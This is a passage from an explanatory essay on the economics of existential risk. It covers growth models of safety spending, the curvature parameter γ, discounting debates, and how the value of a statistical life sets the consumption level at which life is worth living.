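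The redundancy model, however, assumes that safeguards fail independently. An earthquake, a power failure or a corrupt manager could disable several at once, and adding more of the same safeguards would then protect much less than the formula implies. The model gives good reason to doubt the basic model's enormous sacrifices, but its own smaller sacrifices depend on people continuing to find safeguards that fail for different reasons.

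### When consumption should stop growing

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also analyze a much wider class of hazard functions, still with γ above 1. They require that the hazard rise with x at least as fast as it rises with A, that safety spending not have increasing returns, and that a society that consumes nothing face no hazard. For this class, the hazard falls to zero whenever consumption grows without limit. As consumption rises, a small sacrifice reduces welfare by less and less, so the planner would not tolerate a hazard that stayed above zero.

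Even if the hazard approaches zero, it may fall too slowly for the total risk to stay finite. The tolerated hazard depends on C^(1−γ), so consumption has to grow faster than t^(1/(γ−1)), as long as the effect of a cut in x on the hazard stays bounded. That means growing faster than linearly at γ = 2, faster than t² at γ = 1.5 and faster than t¹⁰ at γ = 1.1, all of which exponential growth eventually exceeds.

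For some hazard functions, the planner should let consumption growth end, even though technology keeps improving. To find out, hold consumption at some level C while A rises without limit, and compare the benefit of slightly more safety with the benefit of slightly more consumption. The ratio is

R(C) = the limit, as A grows, of (∂δ/∂x) × (C^γ/A) × 1/(ρ(γ−1)),

with the derivative taken at x = C/A. Let R* be the value that R(C) approaches at very high levels of consumption. If R* is at most 1, consumption should grow without limit. If R* is above 1, it should not, because beyond some point more safety is always worth more than further consumption.

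In the basic model, R(C) is proportional to A^(α−β), which goes to zero because β is greater than α. Improving technology makes any given level of consumption ever safer, so society always chooses more consumption eventually.

Growth ends if α equals β. The hazard then depends only on consumption, so better technology doesn't make a given standard of living safer. Suppose both exponents are 2 and the hazard in 2024 matches the published simulation. With γ = 1.5 and ρ = 2 percent, consumption should stop growing at about 1.4 times its 2024 level. The hazard would then stay at about 0.2 percent a year, so catastrophe would still be certain eventually.

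A lower discount rate makes the future more valuable and so raises R(C). This can turn unlimited growth into an eventual halt, but never the reverse. For many hazard functions, however, R* is zero or infinite at any positive discount rate, so the discount rate doesn't affect whether growth ends. In those cases, the outcome depends mainly on technology, specifically whether a richer society can provide the same standard of living more safely.

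### Estimates of γ

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe estimates of 2 or less as standard in macroeconomics. They cite three older studies to support a value above 1, and these differ widely in method and result.

Robert Hall's *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (1988) studied how saving responds to interest rates. If extra consumption loses its value slowly, people should readily postpone spending when rates are high. Hall found hardly any such response, which implies a γ of 10 or more. Deborah Lucas (1994) studied the returns on shares and bonds. Shares have earned so much more than bonds that standard models can explain the gap only if investors are very risk-averse.

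Raj Chetty's *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (2006) estimated γ from the hours people work. If extra income quickly lost its value, people would work much less when their wages rose. They mostly do not, and Chetty concluded that γ is unlikely to be above 2 and averages about 1. This is good evidence against a very high γ, but it gives little support for a γ safely above 1.

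More recent estimates still differ. Ben Groom and David Maddison (2019), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, combined several methods, including evidence from income taxes, and estimated the elasticity at about 1.5. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected about 1,000 published estimates based on consumption data. After correcting for publication bias, they found an average of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

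A γ of about 1.5 is therefore reasonable, but the evidence also allows values near 1, where long-run survival in the model becomes unlikely or impossible. Averages across studies cannot distinguish a γ of 1.1 from one of 0.9, even though survival is possible only at the higher value.

All of these studies cover people at present or past incomes, but the long-run result depends on societies hundreds or thousands of times richer. Extra consumption may lose its value quickly between $20,000 and $200,000 a year, but new technology may later make possible experiences far better than anything people can buy now. Welfare might then have no ceiling, even if every estimate of γ today were well above 1. γ could also be below 1 at present incomes and rise later. Assuming a constant γ excludes both possibilities.

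### One number for several attitudes

The studies also measure different things. Saving shows how much people want to smooth consumption over time, portfolios show how averse they are to financial risk, and progressive taxes may show how much a society dislikes inequality. The usual utility function uses a single γ for all three attitudes, even though a person could accept large swings in income from year to year and still hate gambling, or the reverse.

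The name "risk aversion" is also misleading for existential risk. Suppose life is equally good every year and the planner doesn't discount. One policy guarantees that civilisation lasts 100 more years, and another gives an even chance of immediate extinction or 200 more years. The standard planner is indifferent between them whether γ is 0.5 or 5, because both offer 100 good years on average. γ measures aversion to gambles over consumption within a year, and the planner has no aversion to gambles over how many years there will be.

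Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, separate these attitudes. They compare the standard way of adding up welfare,

U = ∫ e^(−θt) u(C_t) dt,

with an alternative that they call multiplicative:

U = [1 − exp(−ε ∫ u(C_t) dt)]/ε.

Both integrals run from now until the catastrophe. In the standard version, θ measures pure impatience. The alternative has no impatience, but a positive ε makes the planner averse to gambles over civilisation's total welfare. The curvature of u still determines how much the planner wants to smooth consumption over time, so smoothing and aversion to survival gambles have separate parameters.

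If εu equals 0.015 a year, a planner with the multiplicative preferences values an even chance of 0 or 200 years the same as about 43 certain years. A planner offered 100 certain years instead would give up as many as about 57 of them to avoid the gamble.

The two planners are hard to distinguish by their ordinary economic behaviour. A planner who is averse to survival gambles also gives extra weight to the near future, since later generations may never exist to enjoy what earlier ones save for them. When consumption and the hazard μ are constant, the standard planner's discount rate is θ + μ and the multiplicative planner's is εu + μ. If ε = θ/u, both choose the same long-run interest rate and the same capital stock.

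Under the same conditions, the multiplicative planner would sacrifice 1 + θ/μ times as much as the standard planner for a given reduction in the hazard. With θ = 1.5 percent and a hazard μ of 0.1 percent a year, the ratio is 16. The standard planner discounts lost years because they are far away, so only the next several decades count for much. The multiplicative planner does not discount for distance in time and so counts the full expected lifetime of civilisation, which at that hazard is 1,000 years.

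To see how much this matters for policy, Bommier and colleagues built a simplified version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. They chose γ = 2.1 to match its initial saving rate of 22 percent and set θ to 1.5 percent. In this model, greenhouse gases raise the chance of an irreversible collapse, and society can spend output on cleaner production. When the planners ignored this danger, the two versions had almost the same paths of consumption and investment, even after a sudden 5 percent rise in productivity.

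Once the planners took the danger into account, their policies diverged. In a low-risk case, tripling the stock of carbon from its pre-industrial level raised the hazard by 0.01 percentage points a year. The standard planner used no cleaner technology, and emissions stayed close to their original path. The multiplicative planner also began with the dirty technology, but soon cut emissions heavily and kept the carbon stock from doubling.

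In the high-risk case, where the hazard from carbon was 100 times greater, the multiplicative planner immediately devoted about 40 percent of output to reducing emissions. The standard planner used no cleaner technology in the first years and made smaller cuts later. Its policy in the high-risk case was close to the multiplicative planner's in the low-risk case, so changing the attitude to survival gambles had about the same effect as making the hazard 100 times greater.

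The climate model differs from the growth model in several ways, including that in its main case people survive the collapse with about 15 percent of their initial consumption. But the factor of 1 + θ/μ roughly indicates how the same change could affect when precaution begins. In the growth model's simulation, the first small sacrifice in 2024 recovers only 45 percent of its cost. That sacrifice would already be worthwhile if the planner valued safety three times as much, and the factor would be 21 with a discount rate of 2 percent and a hazard of 0.1 percent.

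Whether planners should have such preferences is an ethical question. Ralph Keeney and Peter Fishburn considered it natural to prefer a known number of deaths to a gamble with the same average, because the gamble could end in a catastrophe. Marc Fleurbaey has argued for nearly the opposite view. If some people will die in any case, a planner may see some value in everyone sharing the same fate, because that outcome is equal. A multiplicative planner may also reject a policy that would give every individual the best prospects, just to reduce the risk to the group as a whole. Bommier and colleagues take no side, but they object to settling the question by defaulting to the standard formula for its ease of use.

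Direct evidence about ε is scarce too. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber inferred it from an interest rate, assuming that aversion to survival gambles explains all of the discounting that others attribute to impatience. If impatience explains part of it, the right policy lies somewhere between the policies that the two explanations imply. In the published version of their paper, *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (2015), they conclude that a fairly high discount rate may be compatible with large cuts in emissions, provided it reflects a dislike of catastrophe.

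With impatience (θ) reduced to 0.1 percent and ε adjusted to match, the two planners followed nearly the same path, mainly because the standard planner cut emissions much more than before. The multiplicative planner's policy changed little.

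## Discounting and the value of the future

Economists give less weight to the future for four reasons. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, ρ covers impatience and unavoidable natural risk, the survival probability S_t covers the danger that society itself creates, and the utility function covers the lower value of consumption to richer people. The table shows the weight each reason leaves on 2124, as seen from 2024, in the published simulation.

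| Reason | Where it enters | Weight left on 2124 |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience and natural risk | e^(−ρt) | 14% |
| Risk that society creates | S_t | 86% |
| Lower value of consumption to richer people | u(C) | 20% |

The three weights multiply to about 2.3 percent, which is the value of an extra unit of consumption in 2124 relative to one in 2024. A year of life in 2124 has a weight of about 12 percent, because the last row doesn't apply to it. Richer people gain less from another unit of goods, but being richer doesn't reduce what they gain from being alive. Interest rates are prices for moving goods through time, so a planner who used one to weigh a future catastrophe would discount the lost lives far too heavily.

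Natural risk makes up almost none of ρ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate below one in 870,000 a year, which is about 17,000 times smaller than 2 percent, so a ρ of 2 percent is nearly all impatience. Population growth can lower ρ. If the population grows by 1 percent a year and the planner adds up everyone's welfare, a ρ of 2 percent consists of 3 percent for impatience and natural risk, minus 1 percent for growth.

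The discount rate ρ must exclude human-made risk because the planner can change that risk. Stern used a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year to allow for the chance of extinction, whereas in the growth model that 0.1 percent is a hazard that policy can lower.

### The ceiling on the value of the future

When γ is above 1, a year of life can never be worth more than 1/(γ−1). Suppose every future year were worth that much and no catastrophe ever came. The value of the future would then be

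∫ e^(−ρs) × 1/(γ−1) ds = 1/(ρ(γ−1)),

because a permanent stream of 1 a year, discounted at ρ, is worth 1/ρ. Real futures fall short of this, since consumption is finite and some risk remains, so the formula gives a ceiling on v. In the simulation the ceiling is 100, and v is about 73 at onset and 81 in year 200. (If life is at first worse than no life, a high ρ can even make v negative, because the bad years come first.)

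Halving ρ from 2 to 1 percent doubles the ceiling on v to 200. If v is at its ceiling in both cases, the onset condition, A^(−(α+γ−1)) = δ̄βv, implies that precaution starts at 2^(−1/1.5), or 0.63, of the former technology level. With technology growing at 2 percent a year, that is about 23 years earlier. After onset, doubling v lowers consumption by about 24 percent and the hazard by about 43 percent at each technology level, as already described.

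In the full solution, v is still below its ceiling at onset, but this hardly changes the answer. With ρ at 1 percent, v at onset is about 141 instead of 73, and onset moves from about 2049 to 2027. The chance of long-run survival from 2024 rises from about 65 to 77 percent.

### What patience cannot do

Long-run survival requires a γ above 1 whatever the discount rate, so when γ is 1 or less, greater patience delays the catastrophe but does not prevent it. The table uses the simulation's values for all parameters except γ and ρ.

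| ρ | Long-run hazard at γ = 0.5 | Average wait at γ = 0.5 | Chance that an old society doubles its age at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% a year | 200 years | 50% |
| 1% | 0.17% a year | 600 years | 71% |
| 0.6% | 0.03% a year | 3,000 years | 81% |

At γ = 0.5, the wait grows without limit as ρ falls towards its lower bound of 0.5 percent, but is finite at every higher rate. A patient planner with a low γ puts more value on both survival and the endless improvements in consumption, so some danger is always worth accepting.

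### Patience compared with wealth

People who want society to take long-run risks seriously often argue for a lower discount rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that making society richer pushes policy in the same direction. They compare a permanent rise in technology, by a factor m, with dividing ρ by m, for a society with γ above 1 that already takes precautions and whose v is near its ceiling. The hazard at every later date changes by these factors:

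- higher technology: m^(−(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1))
- lower discount rate: m^(−β/(β+γ−1)).

Wealth and patience lower the hazard equally when (β−α)(γ−1) = β, which means γ = 2 + α/(β−α). Wealth lowers it more than patience does when γ is above that value, and less when γ is below it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the effects of greater wealth and a lower discount rate as comparable in scale, which overstates the effect of wealth at their own parameter values. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology and halving ρ lower the hazard equally only at γ = 3. At γ = 1.5, doubling technology lowers it by 13 percent and halving ρ lowers it by 43 percent. To match the effect of halving ρ, technology would have to be 16 times as advanced, which takes about 139 years at 2 percent growth. If safety spending is more effective, with β = 20, technology would have to be a little over four times as advanced.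 But because α is positive, the two effects are always equal at a γ above 2, and standard macroeconomic estimates of γ are 2 or less.

Before onset, a 10 percent jump in technology moves society about five years ahead on the same path. This lowers cumulative risk by about 0.001 if the jump happens in 1949 and by about 0.005 if it happens in 2024, because the years skipped from 2024 are more dangerous. Dividing ρ by 1.1 lowers cumulative risk by about 0.03 in either year. The one clear advantage of wealth is that people can consume more.

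### Whether a planner should be impatient

Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued against impatience in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). The argument has three premises:

1. Equal benefits to different people matter equally.
2. The date at which someone lives is no more relevant to this than the place.
3. Uncertainty and rising wealth often go with the passage of time, but they are separate considerations, and a planner should count each of them directly.

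It follows that a planner should discount for risk and for wealth, but not for time itself. Otherwise, a long enough delay can outweigh almost any number of people affected. If the planner discounts for time itself at 2 percent a year, one death today counts for more than 20,000 deaths five centuries from now.

Stern's review took this side in the economics of climate change, and William Nordhaus opposed it. Stern added his 0.1 percent to 1.3 percent for rising wealth (γ = 1 and growth of 1.3 percent), and so discounted future consumption at 1.4 percent a year. Nordhaus used 1.5 percent for impatience and γ = 2, and arrived at about 5.5 percent. A dollar of climate damage a century from now is worth about 25 cents today at Stern's rate and less than half a cent at Nordhaus's.

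Nordhaus's main objection was that a discount rate should fit how people actually save and invest. He argued that a planner who uses a much lower rate replaces the public's preferences with a philosopher's. He also showed that Stern could have kept impatience near zero and still matched market interest rates by choosing a higher γ, which would have removed most of the case for steep early cuts in emissions.

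A higher γ has the opposite effect for existential risk from the one it has in climate economics, where it means that richer descendants need less help from us. In the growth model, a higher γ makes richer descendants care less about extra consumption, so they spend more on staying alive and the hazard falls faster.

Basing the discount rate on actual behaviour has its own problems. When people choose between consuming now and consuming later, they reveal impatience about their own consumption. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that this gives little reason to discount effects on people who are not yet born. Observed behaviour also doesn't give a single discount rate. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 percent a year on average, while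 macroeconomic models typically use about 5 percent.

A harder objection is that a planner with no impatience may demand too much. If the planner in the published simulation discounts only for natural risk, at one in 870,000 a year, the ceiling on v is about 1.7 million. The best policy in 2024 would then give up nearly 98 percent of consumption for the sake of later generations. This would leave people at about a fifth of the neutral level, with lives worse than no life. Much of this sacrifice comes from the assumption that safety is expensive, but with β = 20 it would still be about 43 percent.

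Cowen and Parfit reply that if there is a limit to what one generation must give up, the planner should apply that limit directly. Discounting is a poor substitute, because it also lets people impose grave harms on the distant future for small gains. They similarly reply that the claim that we owe more to those close to us may justify favouring our children over strangers, but not a weight that shrinks towards zero with every further century.

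The model does not settle this ethical dispute. The answer affects how early the sacrifices start and how large they are, but not whether survival is possible.

### When the future itself looks dangerous

Even a planner with no impatience gives less weight to a future that may never arrive. If welfare is constant at u a year and the hazard is constant at δ, the value of the future is

v = u/(ρ + δ).

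A lasting hazard therefore works exactly like extra discounting. With u at its ceiling of 2, it matters much more to a patient planner:

| Constant hazard | v at ρ = 2% | v at ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% a year | 95 | 1,000 |
| 1% a year | 67 | 182 |

Many people who think existential risk is high also think that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second. He starts with a simple model from Toby Ord, in which every century has the same value and the same risk r of extinction, nothing of value follows extinction, and there is no discounting for impatience. The expected value of the future then equals the value of (1−r)/r centuries. That is 4 centuries at a risk of 20 percent per century, and 999 at 0.1 percent.

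If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, with no effect on later centuries, the probability of extinction this century falls by f × r. Surviving the century is worth 1/r centuries, so the gain is f centuries whatever the risk is. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. Removing one percentage point, however, is worth a twentieth of a century at 20 percent and half a century at 2 percent.

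More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. At a risk of 20 percent per century, a 10 percent cut in the risk for this and every future century would be worth only five-ninths as much as the present century. If the value of a century grew in proportion to the square of time, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk alone would be worth 4.5 times as much as the present century at a risk of 20 percent, and 49,950 times as much at 0.2 percent.

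Thorstad concludes that the best way to hold both that risk is high now and that reducing it is enormously valuable is to suppose that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the value falls to 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, to 0.1 centuries. He doubts that the danger will pass so soon or that the risk Kuznets curve shows it will.

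The simplest reply is that nobody has to be confident about this. Someone who sees only a one in ten chance that the danger will last two centuries and the risk will then fall to 0.01 percent would still value the cut at about 16 centuries, because it would be worth 160 centuries in that case. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a response to Thorstad, makes a related point about constant risk. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's estimate of 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally credible, society's expected lifespan is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years, which is equivalent to a constant risk of 0.018 percent a year. This is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's because most of the expected future lies in the case where Ng is right.

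These replies restore a high value for safety by putting most of the weight on scenarios in which later risk is low. Thorstad is right that a high estimate of present risk isn't by itself a reason to expect low risk later.

For an impatient planner the argument has much less force. A risk of 20 percent per century is about 0.22 percent a year, which is small beside a ρ of 2 percent. The gain from a small proportional cut in this year's hazard depends on δ × v, and in the constant case

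δv = δu/(ρ + δ).

When ρ is zero, δ cancels and Thorstad's result follows. When ρ is 2 percent, raising the hazard from 0.1 to 1 percent makes the same proportional cut seven times as valuable, even though the future is worth less. For this planner, higher risk now raises the value of the cut by more than higher risk later lowers it.

The same formula helps interpret *The Paradox of Doom*, in which Growiec and Prettner argue that recognising extinction risk weakens the incentive to prevent it. Their model has a constant yearly risk of extinction, M, a constant yearly risk, m, that a person dies for ordinary reasons, and no other source of impatience. A selfish person, who doesn't care whether they die alone or with everyone else, discounts next year by a factor of (1−M)(1−m). A family line can replace its dead through births, but not after extinction, so when its size is constant it discounts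 by 1−M alone.

If m is 1.25 percent and people's estimate of extinction risk rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, the selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.35 to 2.24 percent. The family's discount rate rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, so the people who care most about their descendants change their outlook the most. Growiec and Prettner suggest this could help explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

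The conclusion fits some kinds of spending better than others. A research programme that produces results in 50 years is less attractive if the chance that anyone will be there to use them falls from 95 to 61 percent. A measure that removes a fixed amount of risk this year is also less attractive, because the future it protects is less valuable. But a measure that removes a given proportion of the risk removes more when the risk is larger. This fully offsets the lower value of the future if there is no impatience, and more than offsets it if there is. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk of extinction. In the growth model every precaution lowers that risk, so their paradox gives the planner little reason to limit precautions. The paradox may still explain how voters behave, but the paper derives it from theory and doesn't test whether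 people become less patient when they learn of a greater extinction risk.

### Whether only extinction is permanent

A planner without impatience has a further reason to single out extinction. Parfit held that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the one that kills 99 percent. Survivors could rebuild, but extinction would prevent every later generation.

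Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question whether the population would recover. They imagine governments that care only about people alive now and divide their safety budget among different risks as well as they can. A donor who cares equally about all generations then has a little money to add. Governments have already equalised the benefit to present people from the last dollar spent on each risk, so the donor should compare risks by the ratio

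share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost.

For extinction both shares are 100 percent, so the ratio is 1. For a smaller disaster it depends on how many children the survivors have:

| Model of fertility | After a disaster that kills half the population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms set family size | population stays half as large | 1 |
| Barro–Becker, in which parents weigh income and wages | population ends up below half its former path | above 1 |
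| Malthusian, in which natural resources limit population | population recovers fully | near 0 |

The Barro–Becker result comes from two opposing effects. Survivors have more land and machines each, so they can afford more children. Their wages also rise, so they give up more income for time spent raising children. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the first effect is stronger for disasters that kill less than about 13 percent of people, and the second is stronger for larger ones. The ratio is highest for disasters that kill around 35 percent.

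If a war destroyed half the capital along with half the people, wages and wealth per person would stay the same. Each survivor would have as many children as before, so the population would remain half as large. Preventing such a war would again have a ratio of 1.

Alexandrie and Eden also estimate the cost of permanently increasing the population. Bed nets save a life for about $5,000, and providing that person with an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the population stayed larger for as long as humanity survives, $100 spent this way would add about 275 billion future lives, roughly 1,000 times a published estimate for $100 spent on biosecurity. They warn against taking such numbers literally, and the result depends on today's fertility behaviour continuing indefinitely.

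The best reply is that limits on resources may return, either because groups that have more children come to make up most of the population or because machine labour multiplies until it runs short of energy or land. Smaller disasters would then have no lasting effect. Such futures might contain most of the people who will ever live, so they could dominate the calculation even if they are unlikely. Alexandrie and Eden answer that fertility is already below replacement in many countries, and that even in a Malthusian world the permanent loss of farmland would reduce the population for good.

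Alexandrie and Eden's argument raises the relative value of preventing disasters other than extinction, without lowering the value of preventing extinction itself. The hazard in the growth model includes only existential catastrophes, so a planner who accepted the argument would have more to gain from any precaution that also prevents smaller disasters, and would start taking such precautions sooner.

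## The consumption level at which life is worth living

The value of the future depends on how much better a year of life is than no life. The constant in the utility function sets that difference. It doesn't affect choices about saving, because it adds the same amount to the value of every plan, but it affects choices that change the risk of extinction.

Jones leaves the constant free, as ū:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

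Death still has a utility of zero. At γ = 2, the formula becomes u = ū − 1/c. Suppose a society can safely consume 4 units this year, or choose 5 units with a 3 percent chance that everyone dies before consuming them.

| Constant, ū | Welfare of the safe option | Expected welfare of the risky option | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.776 | risky |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.716 | safe |

The extra unit of consumption adds 0.05 to a year's welfare in both rows. The expected loss from the risk is 0.024 in the first row and 0.084 in the second, where there is more welfare to lose.

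When γ is above 1, the second term of the formula is negative, so without a positive constant ū, every life would be worse than death. The neutral level is the consumption at which the two terms cancel. At γ = 2 it equals 1/ū, which is 1 in the first row and 1/3 in the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model sets ū to 1/(γ−1), which puts the neutral level at 1.

### What people pay to avoid dying

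Economists can't infer ū from saving behaviour, so they look at choices that involve a risk of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $740 a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their risk of dying. Together they receive $7.4 million, and on average one more of them dies. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life.

In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) convert this figure into a value for one year of life. They divide the US Environmental Protection Agency's value of $7.4 million, in 2006 prices, by the 40 more years that a middle-aged American could then expect to live, which gives $185,000 a year. Americans consumed about $38,000 each in 2006, including what the government provided, so the value of a life-year, V, was 4.87 years of consumption.

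They use V to measure economic progress by total welfare, which depends on the number of people as well as their standard of living. One percent more people is worth as much as V percent more consumption per person. Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person grew about sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but Mexico's population tripled while Japan's grew by 30 percent. Total welfare grew by 8.6 percent a year in Mexico and 4.9 percent in Japan. Across 101 countries it grew by 6.2 percent a year on average, and about two thirds of that came from population growth.

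The estimate of V is rough. The US Department of Transportation recommends testing safety rules against values of a statistical life from $4 million to $10 million for 2001, which correspond to a V of about 3.4 to 8.5. Adhami and colleagues also do not discount the 40 years. At the growth model's 2 percent discount rate, 40 years of constant consumption count as only 27.5 years, which would raise V to about 7, although expected consumption growth would lower it somewhat.

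Trammell and Aschenbrenner started from an estimate of about 5 for the United States in 2019. They raised it to account for growth since then, lowered it because their planner governs every country advanced enough to use dangerous technology, and settled on 4.

### From the value of a life-year to the neutral level

A year of life is worth u(c) in welfare, and one more unit of consumption is worth c^(−γ). Dividing the first by the second gives the value of the year in goods, and dividing again by c expresses it in years of consumption:

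V = u(c)/c^(1−γ) = ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1).

If c is measured in multiples of the neutral level, ū is 1/(γ−1) and the formula becomes

V = (c^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ−1), or V = log c when γ = 1.

Solving for c gives

c = (1 + (γ−1)V)^(1/(γ−1)), or c = e^V when γ = 1.

With V = 4 and γ = 1.5, the bracket is 3 and the exponent is 2, so people consume 3² = 9 times the neutral level. The table gives this ratio for other values of V and γ.

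| γ | V = 2 | V = 4 | V = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 55 | 2,981 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3 | 4.1 |

When γ is higher, the welfare lost with each unit of consumption rises faster as a person gets poorer, so a given surplus of welfare runs out at a higher level of consumption. The neutral level therefore can't be determined from V alone. With Adhami and colleagues' V of 4.87, the neutral level is about $290 a year at γ = 1, $3,200 at γ = 1.5 and $6,500 at γ = 2. The higher figures exceed what most people consumed in earlier centuries.

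In *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality* (2005), Becker, Philipson and Soares put the neutral level slightly below one dollar a day, close to the lowest of these estimates. They used it to value gains in life expectancy when studying whether poor countries were catching up with rich ones. They found no reduction in inequality of income per person up to the 1990s, but inequality fell once they counted the added years of life.

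### Do the poor value their lives?

Córdoba and Ripoll (2013) argue in *Beyond Expected Utility in the Economics of Health and Longevity* that even a threshold of a dollar a day implies that longer lives made more than a billion people worse off, because they lived on less than that. In Rwanda, life expectancy rose by 16 years between 1990 and 2005 and income per person also rose, yet the standard model counts the period as a loss of welfare.

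Higher values of γ make this much worse. With γ = 2, Adhami and colleagues find that V would have been negative in 84 of their 101 countries in 1960. With log utility and half the usual value of a statistical life, V would have been negative in 67. They find these results hard to reconcile with what people in poor countries pay for safety.

Córdoba and Ripoll cite estimates from India, the poorest country for which they had data. Manufacturing workers there earned an average of $778 in 1990, and their wages implied a value of a statistical life of around $1 million. That is evidence against a neutral level of several thousand dollars, but not against one of a dollar a day, since the workers earned more than twice that. The estimate is also suspiciously large, because it implies that a worker with 40 years left would value each year at more than 30 years' income, over six times the American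 ratio.

A better test is how the value of life changes with income. The formula implies that a 1 percent rise in consumption raises the value of a life-year by γ + 1/V percent, which is 1.75 percent at γ = 1.5 and V = 4. Kaplow's *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion* notes that estimates from labour and product markets put the increase at only 0.5 to 0.6 percent. With V still at 4, even a γ of 0.5 would give 0.75 percent, which is above those estimates.

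Adhami and colleagues also list evidence for the opposite view. Studies that follow a single country over time find that the value of life rises more than in proportion to income, and a study in Kenya found values much lower than American ones. They also cite an interpretation of the evidence in which the value of life rises in proportion to income, so V is the same everywhere. If V is 4.87 at every income, γ must be 0.79, and every life is worth living, however poor.

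That would remove the problem of the poor but create another, because in the growth model a γ below 1 makes eventual catastrophe certain. With V at 4, a γ above 1 requires the value of life to rise by more than 1.25 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. Studies over time are closer to the planner's situation than comparisons between workers, since the planner's whole society gets richer. They give some support for a γ above 1, but a rise that is more than proportional to income could still fall short of 1.25 percent.

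### Ways to avoid a negative value of life

One solution is to let γ vary with consumption. In one test, Adhami and colleagues keep γ at 2 and V at 4.87 for Americans in 2006, but let γ fall as consumption falls, so that life is just neutral at the lowest consumption in their data, Zimbabwe's in 1995, which is about 1 percent of the American level. With a constant γ of 2, the neutral level would be 17 percent. Two utility functions with the same γ and V for Americans can therefore have neutral levels that differ 17-fold or more, so these values determine the neutral level only if γ is constant at lower consumption levels. Córdoba and Ripoll object that the evidence does not show poor people to be less risk-averse.

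The economist Sherwin Rosen suggested in 1988 that very poor people would gamble with their lives. At γ = 2, someone at the neutral level has zero welfare, while an even chance of death or of doubling their consumption has an expected welfare of 0.25, so they should take the bet. If everyone could make such bets, V would never fall below 1. Adhami and colleagues imposed this floor in their 2024 draft when they tested other parameter values. The floor keeps V from going negative, but it assumes that poor people can make such bets and want to. Jones says that, for plausible parameters, this matters only at very low consumption levels and can be ignored. That is reasonable near γ = 1, but not at γ = 2, where the neutral level is about $6,500.

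Córdoba and Ripoll instead use separate parameters for the wish to smooth consumption and the aversion to gambles between life and death, much as Bommier and colleagues do. They set the smoothing parameter to 1.25 and find that American data imply about 0.57 for the other. Life is then worth living at any positive consumption. The value of a statistical life is 153 times yearly income in Zimbabwe and 105 times in Luxembourg, because Zimbabweans live shorter lives. Greater wealth alone would not make a planner with these preferences willing to give up a larger share of consumption for safety, so the wealth effect that lets a society with γ above 1 survive would be missing.

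### What willingness to pay measures

Wage studies measure how people trade money against risk, and a rich person may pay more to reduce risk simply because money matters less to them. Courard-Hauri and Lauer (2015) argue that differences in willingness to pay do not show that the rich value their own lives more. The formula is consistent with this. At γ = 2, raising consumption from 5 to 10 times the neutral level multiplies the value of a life-year in goods by 4.5 but raises the welfare of that year by only 12.5 percent. V divides by the value of an extra unit of consumption, which corrects for ability to pay only if γ is right.

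The effect of fear is harder to remove from V. People may pay to avoid death because they dread it or because their children depend on them, and both motives raise V without making an ordinary year any better. Someone whose life contains more suffering than happiness may still be terrified of dying. If these motives made up half of an estimated V of 4, the true V would be 2. At γ = 1.5, the neutral level would then be a quarter of present consumption instead of a ninth.

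Most of the lives lost to an existential catastrophe would be ones that had not yet begun, so the planner also has to judge whether a life is worth starting. Adhami and colleagues assume that the answer is the same as for extending a life. On this assumption, an American who needs nearly 5 percent more consumption to accept a 1 percent shorter life would need the same increase to accept a 1 percent chance of never having been born. They admit that an added year could be worth more than an average year, because people build up relationships and experiences as they age, or less, because their health declines.

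Wage data cannot test this convenient assumption. People who are already alive have plans to finish and people to stay with, which those who might have been born do not, so a person's wish to go on living is weak evidence that creating that life was good. It is still some evidence, because people want to live another year mostly for what it will contain, and new lives would contain the same things.

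Luttmer (2024), in *Living Large or Long?*, asks people to choose between stories of completed lives whose length and lifetime income vary at random, rather than asking about small risks of death. Such choices depend less on the immediate fear of dying, and they show how much people differ. But they are hypothetical and still compare longer lives with shorter ones, rather than a life with no life at all.

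A value based on small risks may also be wrong for large ones. Hammitt (2020) notes that, in the standard model, people pay less per unit of risk reduction when the reduction is large. This hardly affects the planner's first step, because a 1 percent sacrifice in 2024 would lower each person's yearly risk by about 2 in 100,000, which is as small as the risks in ordinary jobs.

### How a better life brings precaution forward

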